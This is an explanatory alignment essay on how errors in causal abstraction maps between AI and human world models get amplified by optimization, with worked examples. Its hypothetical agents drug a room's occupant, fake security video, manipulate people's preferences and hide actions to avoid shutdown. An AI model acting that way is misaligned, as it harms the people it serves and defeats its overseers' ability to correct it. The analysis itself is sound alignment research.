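# Optimization pressure and the errors of causal abstractions between human and AI world models

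## How could a causal abstraction carry human values to an AI?

A causal abstraction is a formal relation between a detailed model and a coarse model of the same system, under which both predict the same effects when somebody acts on the system. Gases are the usual example. A description of a litre of gas by temperature and pressure leaves out almost everything about its roughly 10²² molecules, but it still correctly predicts what heating the gas will do. Researchers have developed the idea over the past decade, mostly for science and statistics. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, list the interpretation of neural networks among its current uses, where the network is the detailed model and the coarse one is an explanation a person can follow. They also report that the field still has no single formalism and no consensus on which definition fits which situation.

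AI alignment gives the idea another job. People value things like friends, forests and warm rooms. An AI may come to predict the world with a much finer model, and nothing guarantees that friends, forests or warm rooms will be among its variables. If a causal abstraction links the AI's model to the human one, values that people hold in human terms get a meaning in the AI's terms too. Any realistic link will be approximate, though, and it is far from obvious how much an approximate link is worth once an agent chooses its actions by the score they get through it. (The worry is a relative of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to go bad when people make it a target.)

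### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables together with equations that say how each variable depends on the others. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give a very small one. A room has two light bulbs and a window. The variables B₁ and B₂ are 1 when the corresponding bulb shines and 0 when it does not, and L is 1 when there is light in the room. The equation for L is

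L = OR(B₁, B₂, E)

where E is 1 when daylight comes in. Nothing in the model explains the daylight. E is a background condition, and its value comes from outside.

An intervention is an action that sets one or more variables to chosen values. To predict its effect, we replace the equations for those variables with the chosen values and leave every other equation alone. Unscrewing the first bulb makes B₁ equal to 0 whatever the switch does, and the equation for L stays the same. Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. Finding the room dark is good evidence that both bulbs are off, but making it dark by filling it with black smoke doesn't switch off either bulb.

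A causal model also needs a list of allowed interventions, for which its predictions are supposed to hold. Rubenstein and colleagues suppose that nobody can reach the switch and that the window has no curtains, so the only options are to remove the first bulb, the second, both, or neither.

### Translating between two models

Now suppose people can switch the bulbs on and off as they like, and somebody has a coarser model of the same room with only two variables, L and the number N of shining bulbs. In this high-level model, there is light when N is at least 1 or when daylight comes in. The model with separate bulbs is the low-level model.

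The abstraction map τ turns each low-level state into a high-level state. Here it adds B₁ and B₂ to get N, and copies L. A companion map, ω, turns low-level actions into high-level actions. For example, it maps both "first bulb on, second bulb off" and "first bulb off, second bulb on" to "set N to 1".

There are then two ways to get from a low-level action to a high-level result. One can act in the low-level model, let its equations run, and translate the outcome with τ. Or one can translate the action with ω and let the high-level equations run. The abstraction is exact when both routes always arrive at the same place:

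τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every allowed intervention i and every setting u of the background conditions. M_L(u, i) is the state that the low-level model predicts, M_H is the same for the high-level model, and τ_U translates the background conditions. When the two sides differ, the size of the gap is the consistency error. For the bulbs there is none, because the light depends on the bulbs only through whether any of them shines, and N preserves that.

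Some low-level actions have no high-level translation. Suppose we switch the first bulb off and let someone else control the second. No intervention on N matches this action, because it rules out N = 2 but leaves N free to be 0 or 1. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives a general rule for such cases. The rule uses τ to translate every low-level state compatible with an intervention i. If the result is exactly the set of states compatible with some high-level intervention, that intervention is ω(i), and there is never more than one. If no high-level intervention matches, ω(i) is undefined and i cannot be on the allowed list. In the paper's example, an election has 99 voters and the coarse model counts votes in three blocs of 33. Airing an advertisement has a translation in that model, but making voter number 3 vote yes does not.

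Under this rule, τ determines ω. Rubenstein and colleagues had left ω open, and Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition because the looser one admits pairs of models that nobody would call abstractions of each other. In their most extreme case, the two models are completely unrelated, but if we allow only the empty intervention in each, fix the background conditions and pick suitable maps, each model counts as an exact transformation of the other. Exactness guarantees agreement only over the allowed interventions, so it is easy to achieve when there are few of them.

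Exactness is hard to achieve over a long list. The most common way to simplify is to average. Beckers and Halpern describe a case in which many variables feed into many others through weighted sums. If every input has the same total weight, the average output depends only on the average input. Otherwise, two sets of inputs with the same average can produce different average outputs, even though the coarse model represents both sets identically. Rubenstein and colleagues give a cautionary example from medicine. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and ran diet experiments on it. Some found that raising the total increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced it. The total is the sum of LDL, which is harmful according to the consensus Rubenstein and colleagues cite, and HDL, which is protective, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount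 and have opposite effects.

In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered fluid flow as a natural abstraction of colliding particles, but found that even this example does not meet Beckers and Halpern's definition. He concluded that the definition applies more narrowly than it had seemed to. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) hold that high-level models in science are only approximate abstractions. Their main illustration is a model of El Niño built from wind and sea-temperature maps, whose predictions are useful but slightly inaccurate.

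### Why values need a map

Wentworth (2020) explains in *The Pointers Problem* why an AI can't get around this difficulty by asking people what they like. Suppose an AI shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one of those worlds, a genocide is happening in a country the pictures don't show. The person ranks that world equal to the others, but would be horrified to learn about the genocide. If some pictures do show mass graves, through news broadcasts, the AI may learn only that people prefer worlds where the news doesn't show genocide.

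People's values are about the actual state of the world, not their estimates of it. Hardly anyone cares about photon counts at the retina, or about molecules as such. People care about trees, cars and the happiness of strangers. These are latent variables, which a person infers using a model of the world and never observes directly. Wentworth's pointers problem is to specify what those variables correspond to in the world or in another agent's model. Some may correspond to nothing, as when a person sincerely wants ghosts to be happy. Trees do correspond to something, a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

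If an AI that is supposed to help predicts with the human model, its predictions will be as poor as that model is, but its own model may not contain the inputs to human values.

The standard thought experiment replaces human values with a goal that is easy to define but still hard to give to an AI. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks how to specify an agent with practically unlimited computing power that makes as much diamond as possible. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, works through an attempt by programmers who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. In their AI's model, each atom is a basic object with a type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of its neighbours. The utility function counts type-6 objects with exactly four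 type-6 neighbours. When evidence for nuclear physics arrives, the AI's best model of the world contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no type-6 objects.

The sensible repair is now to count nuclei with six protons, but nobody had a formula for that step when the entry was written. Without one, if the agent can only entertain universes made of indivisible atoms, its best explanation of the new experiments is that a gigantic computer made of such atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the output to its camera. The agent would then try to make diamond in the universe that contains the computer. Even the sensible repair requires a choice about carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, because the original definition doesn't specify whether it counts.

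How often real AI systems would run into this problem is an empirical question, but some results are encouraging. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites evidence that humans and neural networks converge on many of the same concepts, and proves when one agent's concept is guaranteed to be a function of another's. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each agent's concept accounts for everything the two parts have in common. The first agent's concept is then guaranteed to be a function of the second's exactly when it can also be determined from either part alone. The paper's textbook example is the temperature of a gas, which meets these conditions when the gas is at equilibrium. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, one chunk provides no further information about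 another. For a concept like this, a map exists in principle, but someone still has to find it.

### Composing values with the map

Suppose there is such a map. Let V be the function that gives each high-level state its value in human eyes. An AI that works with low-level states can score a state s by translating it first and valuing the translation:

score of s = V(τ(s))

Mathematically, this is the composition of V with τ, written V∘τ. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) used this construction for an agent that replaces its own world model, composing the old utility function with a map from the new model's states to the old ones. In the test case, an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor discovers that the corridor has five positions, not four. The composed function still assigns utility 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everywhere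 else.

If the abstraction is exact, the composed score has a property worth having. Apply V to both sides of the exactness condition:

V(τ(M_L(u, i))) = V(M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)))

The left side is the number the AI computes using its own detailed prediction. The right side is the number people would get by describing the action in their own terms and predicting with their own model. An exact causal abstraction carries human values to the AI in the sense that these two numbers are equal for every allowed intervention. The AI can therefore use all its extra detail for planning and still score each plan as people would.

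The equation can hold even if the human model leaves out something people care about. In the bulb example, imagine that the first bulb is above a desk and the second is in a broom cupboard. The count N is still consistent, and a person who values states by N will rate "only the first bulb on" and "only the second bulb on" the same, but someone trying to read at the desk would not. The translation error is the gap between the value assigned to a low-level state through the map and the value people would give that state if they understood it. This error can be large even when the consistency error is zero.

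### A room with ten cells of air

Beckers and colleagues mention a clear example of the problem in passing. When people set a room to 70°F (about 21°C), they do not consider the possibility of reaching that average by superheating one corner and freezing the rest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the room is divided into ten equal cells of air, all initially at 0°C. The AI's low-level model has a temperature for each cell. The human model has only the mean temperature T, from which it predicts comfort on a scale from 0 to 10, with the maximum at 21°C. The map τ averages the ten cell temperatures to give T. People also prefer to use less energy. Both models measure energy use in the same way, and each unit used offsets one point of comfort.

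Two actions are available. Even heating warms all ten cells to 21°C. The other action puts all the heat into one corner cell, which reaches 210°C while the other nine stay at 0°C. The mean is 21°C either way. Both actions add the same heat to the air, which takes 1 unit, but even heating takes another 2 units to run the fan that moves the air around.

| | Even heating | Hot corner |
|---|---|---|
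| Cell temperatures | ten at 21°C | one at 210°C, nine at 0°C |
| Mean temperature, through τ | 21°C | 21°C |
| Comfort predicted by the human model | 10 | 10 |
| Comfort as people would judge it, seeing all ten cells | 10 | 0 |
| Energy | 3 | 1 |

The map is correct about temperature, since both actions translate to "set T to 21" and both produce a mean of 21. It is wrong only about comfort. Averaging would be harmless if comfort were a sum of equal contributions from the cells, but one scorching cell does not make up for nine freezing ones. The hot cell also breaks the condition that made temperature such a well-behaved concept for Wentworth and Lorell. Any cell in the evenly heated room reveals the mean, but no single cell in the other room does, because nine read 0 and one reads 210.

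Beckers and colleagues note that an ordinary heater may have a fan that circulates the air, so turning it up is by far the most likely to produce a fairly even temperature. The mean is a good guide to comfort because of how people heat rooms. One could also exclude the hot corner from the allowed interventions, much as physicists may take the ideal gas law to refer only to gases at equilibrium. The abstraction would then be exact for the remaining interventions. But this exclusion only limits where the abstraction is claimed to hold, and an agent with finer control over the air could still produce the hot corner.

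## Why would maximizing value through an imperfect map favour its errors?

In the ten-cell room, an agent that relies on the human model's prediction of comfort gives even heating a score of 10 − 3 = 7 and the hot corner a score of 10 − 1 = 9, so it picks the hot corner. The model overestimates comfort in the hot corner by 10 points, so the people in the room actually get 0 − 1 = −1. The agent selected this error by comparing the two totals, without looking for a flaw in the model.

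### True value plus error

The score that the agent maximizes is the proxy value, and what people actually care about is the true value. For an action a, write P(a) for the proxy value, G(a) for the true value and e(a) for the difference between them:

P(a) = G(a) + e(a)

This holds for any proxy because it defines e. The error is positive when the proxy overrates an action and negative when it underrates one. For an agent that maximizes P, a point of error counts as much as a point of true value.

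Suppose the agent chooses a when it could have chosen b. Then P(a) is at least as large as P(b), and rearranging gives

G(b) − G(a) ≤ e(a) − e(b)

If b is the best available action, the left side is the agent's regret, the true value it gave up. The agent can therefore lose at most the amount by which the proxy overrates its choice relative to the best one. In the room, the regret is 7 − (−1) = 8, which is within the limit of 10 − 0 = 10 set by the errors for the hot corner and even heating. If all the options have the same true value, the regret is zero and the agent picks the option with the largest error. This also holds approximately when the true values are close together.

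Only differences in error matter here. A proxy that overrates every option by 50 points leads to the same choice as a perfect one.

### The optimizer's curse

Optimization pressure is the strength of the selection for a high proxy value, and searching more options is one way to increase it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) examines the effect of this selection when consultants and managers estimate the value of several alternatives and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, so that its error averages zero, the estimate of the chosen alternative will be too high on average. Smith and Winkler called this the optimizer's curse.

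There is a short proof in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option with the highest true value. Then

P(i) − G(i) ≥ P(i) − G(j) ≥ P(j) − G(j)

The first step holds because no option is truly better than j, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than i. The last expression is j's error, which averages zero because the estimates don't affect which option is truly best. The winner's error therefore averages zero or more.

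The size of the effect is easiest to see when all the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed. The winner is then simply the option with the largest error. With three options, its error averages 0.85 standard deviations, and with ten it averages 1.54. For a hundred options, the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.51. A formula published in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* covers larger searches. It puts the average for n options at about

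(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

standard deviations, which comes to 4.87 for a million options. The second search is ten thousand times as large as the first, and the winner's error hasn't quite doubled.

None of these agents loses anything by its choice, because the options were equally good. Each gets less value than it estimated, but its regret is zero however inflated the winning estimate was. A proxy causes a loss only when its errors make a worse option score higher than a better one.

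This can easily happen if the proxy is less reliable for some options than for others. Suppose an agent considers a hundred ordinary plans, each with a true value of 5 and an error with a standard deviation of 1, and a hundred exotic plans, each with a true value of 0 and an error with a standard deviation of 5. The top-scoring ordinary plan will have an average proxy score of 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, and the top-scoring exotic plan will average 0 + 5 × 2.5 = 12.5. The agent will usually pick an exotic plan and lose 5 points of true value, even though the proxy is unbiased for every plan.

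Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior estimate. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share the same prior, this shrinks every score towards the same point by the same factor, which improves the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged. With the exotic plans, the remedy would change the choice because it would discount their scores much more heavily. But it requires knowing which plans have the noisy scores, which for an abstraction means knowing where the map is inaccurate.

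### When does the largest error win?

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people put pressure on them to control something. Yudkowsky combined this law with the optimizer's curse and called the result Goodhart's curse, meaning that an agent that powerfully optimizes a proxy for human values will tend to find the places where the proxy is too high.

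It's tempting to shorten this to "the agent goes where the error is largest", but that is wrong in two ways. The first is the sign. If the proxy underrates a plan by 1,000 points, that is a huge error, and it drives the agent away. Only overestimates attract. (Underestimates can still be costly, if the plan that the agent avoids was the best one.)

The slogan also ignores true value, which attracts the agent just as much. Suppose an agent searches a million options whose true values and errors vary independently and normally, both around zero. Write σ_G for the standard deviation of the true values and σ_e for that of the errors. On average, the share of the winner's score that consists of error is

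σ_e² / (σ_G² + σ_e²)

With σ_G fixed at 1, three values of σ_e give the following averages, rounded to one decimal place.

| σ_e | Winner's score | True value of the winner | Error of the winner | Largest error among the million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 15.4 | 1.5 | 13.9 | 14.6 |

The best option in the pool has a true value of about 4.9 in every row. When errors vary less than true values, the agent picks an option worth nearly that much, and it passes over options that the proxy overrates by three times as much. Only in the bottom row, where errors vary three times as much as true values, is the option it picks overrated by nearly as much as the most overrated option in the pool.

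Smith and Winkler found the same pattern with three options whose true values are equally spaced and whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. When the options are equally good, the chosen option's estimate is 0.85 too high on average. With a spacing of 1, the overestimate falls to 0.54 and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. With a spacing of 3, these figures are 0.07 and 98%. The overestimates come from their *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007), which replaced original figures that were too low, such as 0.22 for a spacing of 1.

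Even in the bottom row of the table, the winner is 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical option, so an imperfect proxy need not be harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about Goodhart effects in general. Normally distributed errors are a mild case, though. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) stresses that the result of hard optimization depends on how heavy the tail of the error distribution is.

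### An abstraction's errors are not noise

The optimizer's curse needs only random noise. The errors of an abstraction map are of another sort, and mostly a worse one.

The map τ is a fixed function, so it gives the same low-level state the same score every time. The hot corner, for example, always gets 10 points for comfort. Repeating the evaluation with τ therefore won't reveal the overestimate, whereas a second independent estimate of the winning plan would tend to reveal one caused by noise.

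Options can also share errors, and Smith and Winkler point out that errors common to all the options do little damage. Several plans for developing an oil field may depend on the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground, and if that estimate is too high, all the plans look too good. In their example, an analyst compares two equally good options and is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average. If the errors always coincide, the chance falls to 50% and the bias disappears.

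An abstraction's error is the same for all states within a group but differs between groups. Every room with one cell at 210°C and nine at 0°C is overvalued by 10 points, whichever corner is hot, while evenly heated rooms at 21°C are not overvalued. This error doesn't affect the agent's choice of which corner to heat, but it distorts the choice of whether to run the fan.

Any error in a top score must be an overestimate. Comfort in the example cannot exceed 10, so if τ wrongly assigns a state 10 points for comfort, the true value must be lower. An optimizer looks for states with top scores.

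Then there is cost, which I suspect matters more than any of this in practice.

The details that a coarse model leaves out usually take resources to get right. Keeping the air even takes 2 units of energy for the fan, and the proxy doesn't reward evenness, so running the fan only lowers the score. The agent therefore reaches the hot corner just by saving energy, without having to find it by chance in a million random draws.

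One advantage of systematic errors over noise is that people can sometimes predict them. Anyone who knows that τ averages the cells can guess that it will fail for uneven rooms.

### Two ways to use the map

An agent can use an abstraction to plan or only to score, and different errors matter in each case. To separate these cases, suppose somebody is sitting in the room and the human model has a variable C for their comfort. In that model, C depends only on the mean temperature, and is 10 at 21°C and 0 at 0°C. The AI's low-level model includes the occupant's body and behaviour, and τ must now compute C from those.

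One kind of agent plans inside the human model. It translates each action with ω, runs the high-level equations, and values the result. If we omit the background conditions, its score for an action a is V(M_H(ω(a))), where V also subtracts the energy used. This is the agent that scores the hot corner at 9. Nothing it knows about individual cells affects its prediction of comfort. If τ gives the occupant's comfort correctly, taking the action and translating the outcome gives C = 0, while translating the action and predicting the outcome gives C = 10. The gap of 10 is a consistency error.

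Another kind of agent predicts with its own model and uses the abstraction only to score the outcome, so its score is V(τ(M_L(a))). It predicts that the occupant will be miserable, scores the hot corner at −1 and chooses even heating. Consistency error cannot mislead this agent, because its score does not use the human model's equations, but the agent depends entirely on τ.

Suppose the designers defined τ to count occupants as comfortable if they do not complain. An occupant in a hot-corner room complains, so τ correctly sets comfort to 0. A sedated occupant does not complain, so τ counts them as comfortable. Suppose also that a sedative uses no energy and that the human model has no variable for it, so ω leaves it out.

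| Action | Score when planning in the human model | Score when predicting in detail and applying τ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even heating | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Hot corner | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| Hot corner, occupant sedated | 9 | 9 | −1 at best |
| No heating, occupant sedated | 0 | 10 | 0 at best |

The agent with the better predictions avoids the plain hot corner, but it drugs the occupant and leaves the heating off. This is a translation error, because the agent's detailed model represents the cold and the drug accurately, but the score doesn't depend on them in the right way.

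A consistency check would catch the unheated room, because the human model predicts discomfort at 0°C while τ gives 10. It would miss the sedated occupant in the hot-corner room, where both routes give C = 10 and both are wrong. Beckers and colleagues' measure of approximate abstraction has the same limit, because it compares two high-level states, one from each route, and neither contains what τ discarded or misread.

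For the agent that plans in the human model, the total error is the sum of the two kinds:

V(M_H(ω(a))) − G(a) = [V(M_H(ω(a))) − V(τ(M_L(a)))] + [V(τ(M_L(a))) − G(a)]

The first bracket is the consistency error, measured in units of value, and the second is the translation error. For the plain hot corner, the consistency error is 10 and the translation error is 0. With the sedative, the consistency error is 0 and the translation error is 10, ignoring any harm from the drug itself. Predicting in detail removes the consistency error but not the translation error.

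A similar split appears in research on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. In *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024) map a detailed version of such a problem to a coarse one. They measure the map's consistency error separately from what they call the reward discrepancy, which is how far the map distorts rewards. The expected rewards of an action and its coarse counterpart can differ by at most the sum of these two quantities.

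They also prove that the best action in the detailed problem need not translate into the best action in the coarse one, even if the consistency error is zero. In an invented example, an action can turn out badly, fairly or well, and these outcomes are worth 0, 6 and 10 in the detailed model and 0, 3 and 10 in the coarse one. Action A always turns out fairly, while action B turns out well half the time and badly half the time. The two models agree on every probability and on the order of the outcomes, but A has the higher expected value in the detailed model, by 6 to 5, and B has the higher expected value in the coarse one, by 5 to 3.

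*Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that uses a coarse epidemic model, which takes little compute, to discard lockdown plans that score well below the top. It then tests the remaining plans in the detailed simulator instead of trusting the coarse model's winner. This works because the algorithm can observe rewards in the detailed simulator. An agent whose only access to human values is through τ cannot run that second test.

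### Reporting what is so, or what a person would believe

A map like the complaint-reading τ may give correct answers during testing, which would make it harder to avoid. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. An AI searches over sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera will show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those sequences stop a robber, but others replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

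The AI's predictive model must represent the tampering somewhere to predict the video correctly. So Christiano and colleagues propose training another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They suppose that the AI and the humans each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The AI's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

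The intended reporter is a direct translator, which computes each human variable from the AI's variables, for instance by looking through all the points in space for the diamond. But training might instead produce a human simulator, which takes the video and the action sequence and reports what a person who saw them would conclude, even when that differs from what the person should believe.

People can only provide reliable training answers for situations they understand, such as those in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. In those situations the two reporters give identical answers, so the training data cannot distinguish them. If the labellers ever make a mistake, the data favour the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center similarly warns that a search for any map between the two nets may well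 find the human simulator.

Both reporters are candidates for τ. The direct translator has little translation error. The human simulator has none where people understand what is going on and a great deal where a plan fools them. If the AI scores plans with it, a plan that fools the camera gets full marks, and whenever faking the video is easier than stopping the robbery, the search will favour the fake. Extra cameras make faking harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on staying ahead of the AI in this way. (The AI's own model contains the information that the diamond is gone, and whether a capable agent would ignore it is a separate dispute.)

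### Which kind of Goodhart effect is this?

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a proxy can fail under optimization. His examples all involve height and basketball skill. Height is the proxy in three of them, but in the causal example the goal is to be taller and basketball skill is the proxy.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Basketball | Abstraction map |
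|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for noise | A random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is 6′3″ | Random error in a map fitted to limited data |
| Extremal | Very high proxy values occur in unusual conditions, where the old relationship fails | The tallest man on record, at 2.72 m, needed leg braces to walk | The hot corner |
| Causal | An action raises the proxy without going through the goal | Practising basketball in order to grow taller | The sedated occupant, the faked video |
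| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the proxy | Aspiring players lie about their height | A heating contractor who knows that only the mean counts |

The optimizer's curse is a regressional effect, the kind Garrabrant considers most benign and hardest to avoid. When it is the only problem, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice. This kind describes an abstraction map's errors least well, because most of them are not noise.

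Extremal Goodhart fits best. Garrabrant gives a geometric example in which the proxy and the goal are correlated, but only points inside a large circle are possible. An agent that samples a few points and picks the one with the highest proxy value tends to get a high goal value too. If it samples enough points, it ends up at the edge of the circle where the proxy is highest. The goal is only average there, because the circle's boundary now determines the outcome and the correlation no longer matters.

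*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides extremal effects into two kinds. In a change of regime, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes beyond some point, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure and the readings come out too low. In model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that works well enough in the ordinary range. For example, someone might fit a straight line to a curve because the curvature is negligible in the data, and selection then moves to a range where the curvature matters. Averaging the ten cells is such a simplification, and it works in rooms with a fan because the unevenness there is too small to matter. A mean of 21°C is not extreme, but a score of 9 is, since no evenly heated room in the example scores more than 7.

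The second kind is causal, and Garrabrant's test for it is whether the problem goes away when one only finds cases with a high proxy value, without acting to produce them. For example, most people who sit quietly in a room are comfortable enough, so silence is decent evidence of comfort, but not if someone has sedated them. A causal abstraction can have this problem even though it is required to hold under intervention. That requirement covers only the allowed interventions and concerns agreement between the two models, so τ can still compute a variable's value from its effects.

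Adversarial effects need a second party with a goal that the map's errors serve, such as the contractor. An agent that maximizes V∘τ is not an adversary in this sense, because it only pursues a high score. Once other people or AI systems learn how the map works, they can look for its errors on purpose and offer the agent plans that contain them.

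## Would a capable agent exploit errors it can see?

An agent that drugs the occupant and leaves the heating off correctly represents both the cold and the sedative in its detailed model. If it can think of this plan, it can probably also predict that people would be appalled, so it seems odd that it would go ahead. Perhaps a better-designed agent would pursue comfort itself and not a high score for comfort. Perhaps a capable agent would correct the errors it knows about, or would have concepts so close to human ones that there is little to correct.

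### Wanting comfort, or wanting a high score for comfort

Some alignment researchers argue that an agent looks for an evaluator's mistakes only if its designers built it to maximize the evaluator's output. Suppose one component proposes plans, another scores them, and the first is designed only to get high scores. Any plan the evaluator overrates then counts as a success. The agent doesn't have to tamper with anything, because the evaluator can be a fixed mathematical function, such as V∘τ, that the agent applies to its predictions.

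An agent that wants the occupant to be comfortable also scores plans, much as someone looking for a flat compares how nice the candidates seem. But that person wants a flat that is actually nice, so they avoid a letting agency known for flattering photographs. The agent can take similar care when planning, because its goals also guide its choice of what to think about next. If it knows that its scoring is fallible, it can predict that searching every possible plan would turn up some that score well only because of scoring errors. Those plans wouldn't make the occupant comfortable, so the agent has a reason not to search that way.

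An agent that considers only a few sensible plans will still overrate some of them by accident, but the optimizer's curse will be mild.

The argument also lowers the standard an agent's values have to meet. An agent that maximizes a score over all possible plans is safe only if the top-scoring plan is a good one, so a single large overestimate can lead it to choose a bad plan. An agent that cares about comfort could have a slightly unusual idea of comfort and still heat the room, just as two hosts who disagree about the ideal temperature both turn on the heating.

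But this agent still needs an internal way to distinguish comfortable occupants from uncomfortable ones. If its model describes air and bodies in fine detail, it needs an abstraction map from those detailed states to the human concept of comfort, whether designers wrote that map as an evaluator or training produced it. Suppose the agent earned rewards during training in rooms where the occupants were comfortable, and all of those occupants were also quiet. It may have learned to want quiet occupants. Sedating them would then achieve what it wants without fooling it, so its care to avoid fooling itself would not correct the mistake.

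Even an agent that has learned a concept very close to comfort can go wrong if it also tries to save energy. It can slow the fan a little and let the air near the floor get cooler. With each further saving, whether the agent still classifies the occupant as comfortable depends on exactly where its concept of comfort ends, and training on ordinary rooms provides little guidance about that.

Considering only a few plans also helps less than it seems to. Three random plans would be useless, so a capable agent needs a good way of generating plans, and that already involves selection. Picking the best of three plans, each the best of a thousand by the same score, is the same as picking the best of three thousand. If the plans are equally good, the winner's average error is then about 3.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 for the best of three. Another design starts with an empty plan and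 accepts any change that raises the predicted comfort. It never compares all possible plans, but it searches more of them the longer it runs.

The objection holds for consistency error, where the evaluator wrongly predicts what a plan will do. An agent that wants a high evaluation for its plan benefits from such a mistake, but one that wants the occupant to be comfortable is harmed by it and has every reason to improve its predictions. That agent therefore avoids the plain hot corner. Translation error remains, because the agent has no reason to fix a concept that works well for its own purposes.

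Defenders of the objection can answer that an agent with a slightly wrong concept isn't trying to widen the gap between that concept and the human one. But the same is true of an agent that maximizes V∘τ, which exploits an error only when that is the easiest way to a high score. The remaining disagreement is about whether it is easier in practice to train the right goal into an agent or to build an evaluator without exploitable errors, and I don't think the argument about search settles it.

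### Knowing where the map is wrong

Suppose the agent learns for certain that τ overrates sedated occupants by 10 points. If its goal is to maximize V∘τ, it will still prefer the unheated room with a sedated occupant, which scores 10, to even heating, which scores 7. People would give the unheated room a value of 0, but the score doesn't depend on that. The agent will use this fact only where it helps with prediction. For example, if people who discover the sedative will switch the agent off, and this would lower its score, it has a reason to hide the sedative.

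Things are different if the goal is the true value G and the map only provides evidence about it. The agent then chooses the action a with the highest

E[G(a) | everything the agent knows]

Since the proxy value is P(a) = G(a) + e(a), an agent that knows the error can subtract it. The unheated room drops from 10 to 0, even heating stays at 7, and the agent heats the room. It has the same map and the same knowledge as before, but a different goal. (Errors it doesn't know about can still mislead it, though an agent that is unsure of the map can at least be cautious.)

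But someone has to specify G, and "what people meant" may not be a variable in the agent's model either. There are several connected problems here, and solving one doesn't solve the others.

People can't evaluate a whole state of the world, so even a perfect simulation of their judgement would favour plans that look good in the parts they inspect. G therefore has to refer to what people would think with more time and understanding, and someone has to decide what counts as better understanding. Behaviour also doesn't reveal values unambiguously. Someone who leaves the heating off may like the cold, or may want to be warm but overestimate the cost of heating. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because a simple explanation can get a person's values exactly backwards.

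If G depends on what people want, the agent can also raise G by manipulating people into wanting something else. Designers could instead tie G to the values people hold when the agent is first switched on, but the agent may then resist people who later change their minds.

One proposal is to maximize human utility under the AI's beliefs, which would combine human goals with the best available predictions. If U is the human utility function, the agent maximizes E_AI[U | a], the expected utility of an action according to the AI's model. But U takes variables from the human model as its inputs. If the AI's model doesn't contain them, the expression has no meaning until a map supplies them, and it then becomes

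E_AI[V(τ(s)) | a]

This is the agent that predicts in detail and scores with τ. It is also the agent that sedates the occupant.

The alternative is to use human beliefs as well as human utility, E_H[U | a]. There is a decent argument for this even when the AI has a better model. People have little reason to trust a plan based on a belief they don't share, even if the AI has their utility function exactly right. If they do trust the AI's predictions, their own beliefs already support deferring to it, so starting from human beliefs doesn't waste its better model. The relevant beliefs are the ones people would endorse on reflection, which may differ from the ones they hold today.

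People can also defer in this way about things they value. A family may trust a doctor's judgement of a patient's pain more than they trust their own judgement. The AI's estimate of comfort needs to track real comfort, by human standards. Checking whether it matches people's own estimate would be a bad test, because the AI could pass by fooling them.

One compromise is for the agent to maximize human utility under the AI's beliefs but ask for clarification whenever the result differs too much from what people would approve using their own model. In the room example, the unheated room with a sedated occupant scores 10 through the AI's predictions and τ but 0 in the human model, so the agent asks and people refuse. The agent then chooses the hot corner with a sedated occupant, which scores 9 both ways, so it doesn't ask, even though the true value is −1 at best. The safeguard misses this error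 because both scores share it. Describing the whole plan to people, including the sedative, would help here, but only because the plan is simple enough for them to understand.

### Do different minds share the same concepts?

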